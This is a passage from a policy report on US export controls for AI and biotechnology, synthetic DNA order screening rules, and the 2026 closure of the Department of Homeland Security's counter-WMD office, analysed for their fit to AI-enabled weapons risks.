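The lists mostly described technology that already existed, so in 2018 Congress created a way to add newer kinds. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president and several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and existing controls don't already cover it. Officials must use public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments and advice from technical committees. They must also weigh three factors:

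- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- how controls would affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

These three factors address whether a control would work and what drawbacks it would have. The harm the technology could do is considered only under the first test, whether the technology is essential to national security. This design is sensible, but it weighs against controlling anything that foreign laboratories already have, however dangerous it is.

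Once officials have identified a technology, Commerce must at least require a license for exports to countries under an embargo. It can act quickly through an interim control, such as a letter telling one company that it needs a license. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international group control the technology. If the group hasn't done so after three years, the agency responsible can decide whether the United States should keep its own control. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments* points out that only the United States imposes the control until other countries agree, so foreign competitors can still sell the technology.

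### Forty-seven controls, one of them on AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked the public to help identify which emerging technologies were essential to national security and should be subject to export controls. It listed 14 broad categories to consider, including biotechnology and AI. Potential use in weapons of mass destruction was one reason a technology might be considered essential.

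The categories were too broad to control in full, so officials had to find narrower items within each one. The AI category included game playing and speech recognition, so a license requirement for all of it would have covered chess programs and dictation software.

US agencies were slow to put export controls on emerging and foundational technologies in place. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a report for a congressional commission on China, criticized the delay and the lack of clarity about the bureau's method. The bureau had asked for comments on emerging technologies and later on foundational ones, but had taken no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

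The bureau's own count looks better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists 47 controls under section 1758, and 37 of them date from before Rafaelof's report:

| Type of item | Controls | Agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor chemicals | 24 | Australia Group |
| Marine toxins | 4 | Australia Group |
| Laboratory equipment and software | 3 | Australia Group |
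| Electronics, software, spacecraft and other items | 15 | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Software for training AI to analyze geospatial images | 1 (expired) | No other country |

Precursor chemicals make up more than half of the total, and few people would call them an emerging technology. Controlling them is useful, especially since chemical attacks may need less skill than biological ones, but these controls do not show that the new process helped identify new dangers.

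The only AI control covered software for training a neural network to interpret images and three-dimensional scans of the Earth's surface. The Commerce Department introduced it in January 2020 and renewed it twice. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement couldn't agree to adopt it, and it expired in January 2023.

The biological entries relate more closely to current worries about AI. Since October 2021 the list has included software for DNA synthesizers and assemblers that can design and build working genetic elements from a digital sequence. In December 2024 Commerce added machines that make peptides, short chains of the same building blocks as proteins.

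The law's criteria probably explain some of the difference. The bureau considers how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. A peptide synthesizer is a specific product with a limited number of makers, while researchers in dozens of countries publish work on language processing.

### The White House's separate list

The White House keeps a list of "critical and emerging technologies" that is easy to confuse with the one in the 2018 notice. The newest version, in the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026), also has 14 categories, and the bureau reproduces it on the same web page as the 47 controls. The previous version, from 2024, had 18 categories, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*.

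Agencies use this list to decide where to direct research so that the United States stays ahead, so a listed technology can receive more money. The list has no legal force of its own and creates no license requirements, whereas adding a technology to the Commerce list brings more restrictions on selling it.

The strategy connects biotechnology with weapons. The White House says an adversary's engineered bioweapons "could transform the strategic threat space", and it makes countering biological weapons one of its priorities for homeland defense. On AI, it says only that systems approaching human-level general intelligence could bring new threats, and it doesn't mention AI that helps people make weapons.

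### The model-weight rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department tried to control AI models directly. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, or the chips needed to train them, to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. The bureau chose weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while the weights take an enormous amount of computing to produce. Anyone who stole the weights could immediately send copies anywhere.

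The rule covered models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The usual estimate is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

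Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The controls exempted models with published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than the largest published one, so the threshold could rise. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. The bureau thought that no existing model met the criteria.

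The law firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that officials would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and refused them elsewhere. The rule made it harder to get a copy of a model, which a weapons program could run in private after removing its safeguards. But the bureau placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a foreign novice could have gone on asking a chatbot for advice.

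The bureau gave WMD as one of its main reasons for the rule, along with cyberattacks, military uses and surveillance. It cited ODNI's 2024 threat assessment for the claim that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop WMD. The public version of that assessment says much less and mentions new chemical weapons only in passing. The bureau also cited the 2024 Homeland Security report, which supports the claim better, although Callahan saw the danger as still to come. The bureau's case for the rule was therefore a forecast about future models, as it also implied by commenting that no model yet qualified.

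The threshold was poorly suited to the bureau's own example, a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that gives non-experts protocols and helps them solve problems. Such specialized models are usually much smaller than leading chatbots. Evo 2, the DNA model that the phage researchers used, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion units of DNA. By the same formula, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold. Its developers also published the weights, which would have exempted it at any size.

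On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries in the rule's lower tier, but it did not dispute the WMD concern. The model-weight control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until a new rule removed it on November 19, 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

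### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce used the 2018 law to control AI models without publishing a rule. In June 2026, Lutnick issued an order to Anthropic because of fears about cyberattacks. The order relied partly on the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). This was the first time the law was used to control a general-purpose model, nearly eight years after Congress passed it.

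Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter gave no reason for the requirement, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

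The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order blocking Anthropic's Mythos is doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that existing law may not provide it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the underlying problem is that the weights stay in the United States while people all over the world use the model's capabilities.

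Commerce could use the same power to address weapons risks. If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, Commerce could send the developer a similar letter the same day, far faster than it could add an entry to a control list. But export licensing doesn't apply to an American using a model in the United States, even a lone attacker. The June order kept Americans from using the two models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

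### Weapons end uses

The rules on WMD end use are older and broader. An exporter normally checks whether an item is on the list, but these rules require a license for any item covered by the export regulations, even an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. A related rule restricts the help Americans can give to such work, even when they supply no American goods.

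When the bureau dropped Biden's rule in May 2025, it also issued a policy statement applying these catch-all rules to AI training. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the statement with two other documents, one on preventing chip smuggling and one on Chinese-made chips. Under the statement, a company may need a license to supply advanced chips if it knows somebody will use them to train a model for WMD or military intelligence purposes in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The license requirement can also apply to chips for a cloud company that trains models for such a customer.

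This approach improves on a computing threshold because it applies to small models as well as large ones and considers the user's intent, which model tests leave out. But it is hard to prove what a seller knew. A seller can infer a good deal about a customer's plans from an order for a centrifuge designed for uranium, but very little from an order for chips to train a general-purpose model. A weapons laboratory might start using the finished model two years later.

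### Chips and rented computing

Chips are the part of AI development that most resembles the goods export controls were designed for. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because the chips could improve the calculations used to design and test weapons, including WMD.

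Export policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ended its presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and began to consider them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The November 2026 rule that removed the model-weight control also tightened other chip restrictions. Exporters already needed licenses to send advanced chips to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries.

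The rule also dealt with a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in another country's data center, and the bureau had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover computing services, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale reads this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

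The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 750 chips would need roughly 11 years to reach 10^26 operations but only about 11 weeks to train a model like Evo 2. The limit is therefore a much greater obstacle to building a leading chatbot than to building a biological design tool, which it would hinder only slightly.

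### Laboratory equipment

In the same week as the model-weight rule, Commerce put controls on two kinds of laboratory machine: advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers, which identify proteins. It did so partly because these machines can produce large amounts of high-quality biological data for training AI design tools. The controls have outlasted the model-weight rule, though they don't appear among the bureau's 47.

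Export controls on laboratory equipment such as cytometers fit the National Academies' finding that a shortage of data is a major obstacle to designing more dangerous pathogens. A threshold based on computing power would miss a small model trained on unusually good data, while the equipment controls could delay the collection of that data. Cytometers are also easier to track than files because someone has to ship, install and repair them.

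However, the same machines are common in cancer research and drug development. Many foreign laboratories already own them, and companies outside the United States also sell them. A license requirement is more likely to slow a new program than to stop an established one. It also doesn't restrict data that scientists have already published.

### Open models and the value of delay

Export controls work best on chips and machines. They can also work on closed model weights if the developer keeps the weights secure, because there are only a few copies to guard. They don't cover published open-weight models, which the bureau exempted even in the 2025 rule, its most ambitious attempt to control AI.

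China's open models are close behind America's best. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026, and in July it found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. These comparisons measured general ability, but if knowledge useful for weapons follows the same pattern, even perfect control of American weights would delay the spread of a new capability by well under a year.

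Controls may also shorten that lead. After the June order, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would be hurt if their government could "turn off the switch" overnight. A foreign business that worries about losing access has a reason to choose a Chinese model it can download, and more customers would help Chinese developers improve.

In 2025 the bureau considered it valuable to delay the spread of advanced AI to other countries, even though it didn't expect to prevent it forever. It based some of its computing power limits on what developers would need to train models about 12 months, or one generation, behind the best. The delay would give the government time to study the risks of each generation and develop protections before the model weights spread.

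This is a good argument if officials use the delay to reduce the risk. In the hypothetical example at the start, AI raised the expected deaths from biological attacks from 20 to 60 a year. Delaying that increase by eight months would avoid about 27 deaths in total. If officials used those months to get every DNA supplier to check its orders, and this brought the chance of a successful attack back down, they could avoid up to 40 deaths every year.

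## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Officials and outside experts disagree about how much AI helps a would-be attacker, but most want companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what they are selling and who is buying it. The Biden and Trump administrations both adopted the idea. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 recommendations included customer checks, and AI executives and DNA manufacturers have asked Congress for a law requiring screening. As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not passed one. The current federal policy binds only people and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research, and it won't apply in full until October 2027.

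### Why DNA orders are a point of control

A design made on a computer has to be turned into physical DNA, which laboratories often buy. A researcher sends a genetic sequence to a supplier over the internet, and the supplier builds the DNA from chemicals and ships it. The supplier therefore sees the sequence before making the DNA and can decline the order.

The horsepox experiment showed that skilled scientists can build a virus from synthetic DNA without a live sample. JCVI, the research institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, warned that a terrorist might do the same.

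Screening has an advantage over most AI safeguards because it works regardless of which model produced the design, or whether AI was involved at all. A supplier can stop an order even if the buyer used an open-weight model or a biological design tool. Screening mainly lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. It may also reduce the number of attempts, if people know that investigators could trace orders through suppliers' records. It does nothing about chemical weapons, and a state program can avoid it by making its own DNA.

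In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a White House office building to brief officials on AI and pandemics. According to RAND, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration was a good argument for controlling materials but weaker evidence of the risk from AI, because assembly is difficult. Most of the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial found it difficult with a harmless virus.

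### What a supplier checks

In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen orders for synthetic DNA. Software looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological hazards. If it finds one, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

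An order that matches DNA from a dangerous organism is usually legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such DNA. If a university laboratory orders part of a viral gene, an employee at the supplier can confirm that the laboratory exists, that it works on that virus and that the buyer belongs to it. If the same order came from somebody who had no institution and gave no explanation, the supplier could refuse it and call the FBI.

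Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* notes that the consortium updated the protocol in 2017. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

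The software also needs regular maintenance. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a study in *Science* reported in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade suppliers' screening software in computer tests, and the companies shipped fixes before the study was published. A supplier that passed an inspection last year but hasn't updated its software since may no longer be screening well.

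### Guidance, then a condition on grants

In 2006, four years after the poliovirus experiment, a federal advisory board recommended that the government issue screening guidelines. The health department published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses. The final version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary. The department later widened its advice to cover customers who pass DNA on to others and makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory (ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*).

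President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a financial incentive by telling agencies that fund life sciences projects to make screening a condition of their money (Science|Business, *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*). The White House science office (OSTP) published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that attested to following the framework themselves.

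The requirement began on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order, best known for restricting risky experiments on pathogens, also gave the science office 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace Biden's framework.

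The administration continued to support screening in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it called for enforcement in place of voluntary statements. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about fraudulent or malicious customers, and it gave CAISI a role in evaluating AI models for biological and other security risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* cites the plan as recognizing that voluntary measures are insufficient.

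The August deadline passed without a replacement for Biden's framework. On its page about the framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department said that agencies would revise or replace it and that an update would follow. A stricter stage of the framework was still due on October 13, 2026. From that date, suppliers were supposed to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. On October 2, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

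### The November 2026 policy and whom it binds

The White House issued the framework's replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the two differ. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is responsible for most of the work.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group, including subrecipients |
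| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screening systems and tests them and the suppliers by red-teaming |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | Also requires the machine to refuse jobs that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening systems' operators also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

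Approved suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The violation can count against the whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

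These are real penalties. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening solid progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. But the government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, and NIST has to write standards and verify screening systems before the purchasing rule can work as designed.

The policy does not require customers without federal funding, whether private laboratories, companies or individuals, to buy from a supplier that screens. Suppliers can also sell to these customers without screening them. The White House wants agencies to carry out the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this.

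The policy is poorly matched to the threat, because the lone attacker who worries intelligence analysts is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. It would stop that person only if suppliers that want federally funded customers choose to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. Large suppliers with many university customers probably would, since running two systems is inconvenient and an unscreened sale could ruin their reputation. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen.

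### The push for a law

In an open letter on June 3, 2026, scientists, national security experts, former White House officials and the chief executives of major AI companies called on Congress to make screening mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories concede that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but say support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders so investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening.

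The AI executives had a commercial interest in this remedy because it places the legal duty on DNA suppliers, not on AI developers, but that doesn't make it a bad remedy. Virologists, public health experts and critics of the AI companies also signed the letter, and the biosecurity case for screening long predates chatbots.

Congress has several bills to choose from. These three have figured most in the recent debate:

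| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers | Introduced in January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced in August 2026 and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Have NIST do research and convene companies to help develop voluntary standards | Passed by the House in July 2026 |

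Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 3741. The bill covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines that supply people in the United States, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require a review of gaps in federal oversight, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists no hearings or other committee activity on the House bill.

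The bill that advanced furthest would not require suppliers to do anything. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help a later mandate by giving inspectors criteria to check suppliers against, but they would not affect companies that ignore them.

This Congress is about to end, so NTI is aiming for a single bill early in the next one. The bill would combine the strengths of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI wants Commerce to write binding rules within a year and NIST to test screening systems, including against AI-designed sequences.

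California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in that state. Gammack welcomes the effort but prefers a national rule, because separate state laws would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

### Cost and false alarms

Screening takes money and time, and suppliers occasionally have to turn away a sale. In *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, an older WNYC public-radio report, Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who later served on the National Academies' AI panel, explained that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Screening therefore makes up a growing share of the price customers pay. Much of the expense comes from near matches, which a well-paid employee has to investigate.

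The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) answers that several screening tools are free and open-source. This addresses the price of software but not the cost of the employee's time. The better reply is that cost is a reason to require screening. Companies that screen now compete with companies that don't, and Gammack says the ones that skip it may win the order. If every supplier had to screen, none could undercut the others by skipping it.

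A mandate could still favor large suppliers, which can spread the cost over more orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the policy's risks. Companies that already screen have an interest in a law that burdens their competitors. Rules based on free tools and public NIST standards would be harder for them to exploit than rules built around one company's product.

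False alarms are difficult to avoid because so few customers mean harm. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them from people planning an attack, and the software flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless orders. It would flag about 10,000 orders, and only about one in 1,100 of those would be malicious. Customer checks are therefore essential, because the sequence alone can't separate the nine malicious orders from the other flagged ones.

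The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that technically matched but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NIST will need a similar exemption. Under the new policy, flagged orders go straight to federal authorities, and if the standard is too broad, the FBI could receive thousands of reports about vaccine research. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

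### Foreign suppliers, benchtop machines and other routes

An American rule can't directly control a sale between a foreign supplier and a foreign customer, a limit Gronvall raises in *Science*'s report. But foreign companies want American customers, and Hopkins argues that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. This argument is persuasive for big exporters but weaker for a small supplier that sells only in its own region, and the present policy gives such a company no incentive to screen. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

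Benchtop synthesizers are a harder problem, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it. The new policy addresses this by having screening built into new machines. Gronvall points out that many older machines are already in use. The White House encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

Even committed supporters of screening acknowledge that securing benchtop machines has been neglected. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call the November policy a big step, but they know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines. They also say that recent technical advances have forced them to change their strategy, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel wants 80% of suppliers to screen by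 2030, a target that would still leave some suppliers not screening.

Not every biological attack requires synthetic DNA. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five of them, contained a natural strain grown in a laboratory. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

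These objections are reasons not to rely on screening alone, but none is a good reason to leave it voluntary. A check that stops only careless or inexperienced attackers is still worth having, especially if AI mainly brings more of those people within reach of a weapon.

### Why a binding rule has taken so long

The November policy came twenty years after the advisory board's recommendation. For much of that time, many experts thought voluntary guidelines were the better choice. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. This position was reasonable while fairly few companies made most long DNA and the leading ones cooperated. Their cooperation also made the problem look less urgent.

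Nobody has carried out a mass-casualty attack with synthetic DNA, so no disaster has forced a decision on screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening practice as the product of "reactive steps" by the government and private companies.

Legal authority is another obstacle. A president can attach conditions to federal grants, as both administrations did, but a comprehensive screening duty for private sales would need to come from Congress. Hopkins cites gridlock there, as well as the limits of existing jurisdiction. In February 2026, AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* listed four competing bills, including a bipartisan one from Senators Ted Budd and John Hickenlooper. Agreement that suppliers should screen still leaves open which department should write the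 rules and whether they should be compulsory.

The change of administration then caused further delay. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations". Suppliers that had spent money preparing for the 2024 framework learned nine days after it took effect that the White House would revise or replace it. Suppliers may reasonably wait to see whether the next rule survives before paying to comply. The 2026 policy is also only an executive policy, so a future president could revise it too.

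The White House hasn't publicly explained why the replacement took 15 months longer than Trump allowed. One reason may be that it is more ambitious than the framework, with verified software and controls inside the machines. Defining a dangerous sequence is also difficult once officials go beyond a list of known pathogens. But some of the technical work was ready. In November 2025, *NASS response to EO 14292*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, reported that NIST had an effective set of test sequences, with pass/fail standards that industry generally supported.

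EBRC also asked the government to fund NIST's work on the next stage, a definition based on the hazard a sequence poses. A year later the White House gave NIST that job and several others, all "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that the money is assured, and NIST has less than a year to do the work.

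## The loss of counter-WMD offices and the dispute over AI's priority

Under the November 2026 policy on DNA orders, reports of suspicious orders go to authorities such as the FBI, which have to work out which ones matter. By then the FBI had merged its weapons of mass destruction directorate into a larger division, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had broken up the office that wrote its 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons. Specialists who regret these losses disagree about AI. Some think speculation about it distracts officials from weapons that armies already use, while others think AI is a reason to prepare faster.

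### How the CWMD Office closed

In December 2017, Secretary of Homeland Security Kirstjen Nielsen announced the CWMD Office, which was to bring together work from across the department, according to Security Magazine's *DHS Establishes Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (2017). Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* puts its staff at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

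The office was already in a weak legal position before President Trump returned to power. Congress needed to renew its authorization in 2023, and the House voted unanimously to do so, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal in the Senate. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, then prepared to close the office. Talking Points Memo thought DOGE had picked it largely because it was an easy target.

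The administration still needed Congress's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that since fiscal year 2007, spending laws have barred the department from using its general power to reorganize unless Congress explicitly agrees. The administration asked in its 2026 budget request for an exception that would let it dismantle the whole office, and Congress included the exception in the department's 2026 spending law. In May, Coyle (2026) reported in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on his chemical security blog, that the office no longer existed and that its training group had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

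The official explanation of the law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists where each program went. It gives no reason for the closure. Saving money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Congress provided about $375 million for the same functions:

| New home | Money for 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | $216.7 million | Biological detection support, training, help for cities looking for radioactive material, and operating costs |
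| Office of the Secretary | $57.2 million | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, and a center that combines data on biological threats |
| Science and Technology Directorate | $54.4 million | Research, forensics and new detectors |
| Customs and Border Protection | $42.1 million | Mostly radiation monitors that scan cargo and vehicles |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | $4.6 million | Portable detectors |

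Some of these moves make sense, because customs officers already use the radiation monitors and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. Coyle approves of both moves but expects counter-WMD work to lose influence, because a coordinator will now lead it instead of an assistant secretary. The Senate Appropriations Committee says the coordinator must be a senior career-level executive whose job covers explosives as well as CBRN weapons.

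The risk assessment work is the most important part for AI. It shares $33.2 million, about 9% of the total, with the planning of detection systems. A threat assessor in that unit could continue the work of the 2024 report, but the committee's instructions on the transfers don't mention AI. A program that owns equipment can survive a move fairly easily because somebody has to maintain the equipment, but the study of a future threat can stop without anyone outside the department noticing.

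Congress asked the department to explain, within 90 days, how it would ensure "no degradation" of the office's functions. The request called only for a briefing to the spending committees, so the public can't use it to check what happened to the AI work.

### The office's last year and its status now

The office was still active in 2025. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 1,020 operations, engagements, trainings and exercises across 48 states and territories. Mobile teams brought detection equipment and specialists to 132 operations. The office trained more than 3,000 emergency responders, some with real threat materials, and its BioWatch program monitored the air in 32 metropolitan areas for biological agents.

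These figures measure how active the staff were, but not whether an attack had become less likely to succeed. They are also hard to add up, since the department credits BioWatch alone with more than 1,300 events, trainings and exercises. None of the activities the department lists concerns AI.

In *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, an opinion article written for The Hill before the closure, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office from 2023 to 2025, gives better arguments for it than the statistical ones. She says it took less than 1% of the department's budget. She recalls local officials in Seattle telling her that the BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's health and public safety leaders met regularly. According to Callahan, that group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, although BioWatch's sensors weren't designed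 to find it. Such relationships could survive the move to FEMA if someone there keeps organizing the meetings.

By the summer of 2026 the office had lost its programs and its money. A June 23 budget record from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) shows no money approved in the office's own account for training or the cities program. The Congressional Research Service confirmed in August that Congress had agreed to the dismantling. The office remained in the U.S. Code, however, because the spending law hadn't repealed the section that created it. Coyle wants Congress to rewrite that section and to say what the department's scattered counter-WMD staff should now achieve.

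The Science and Technology Directorate, one of the offices that took over counter-WMD work, is expanding its role. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that the directorate has made detecting biological, chemical and agricultural threats one of its top three concerns. Julie Brewer, its deputy head, said in September that it would hire staff for this work. The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway and is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It has also launched a prize competition for AI that helps identify biological threats.

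The directorate is therefore funding AI as a detection tool. This is useful whoever makes the pathogen, but it doesn't replace the 2024 work, which was about how AI might help an attacker long before any pathogen could be detected in the air.

### The FBI, the intelligence center and the military schools

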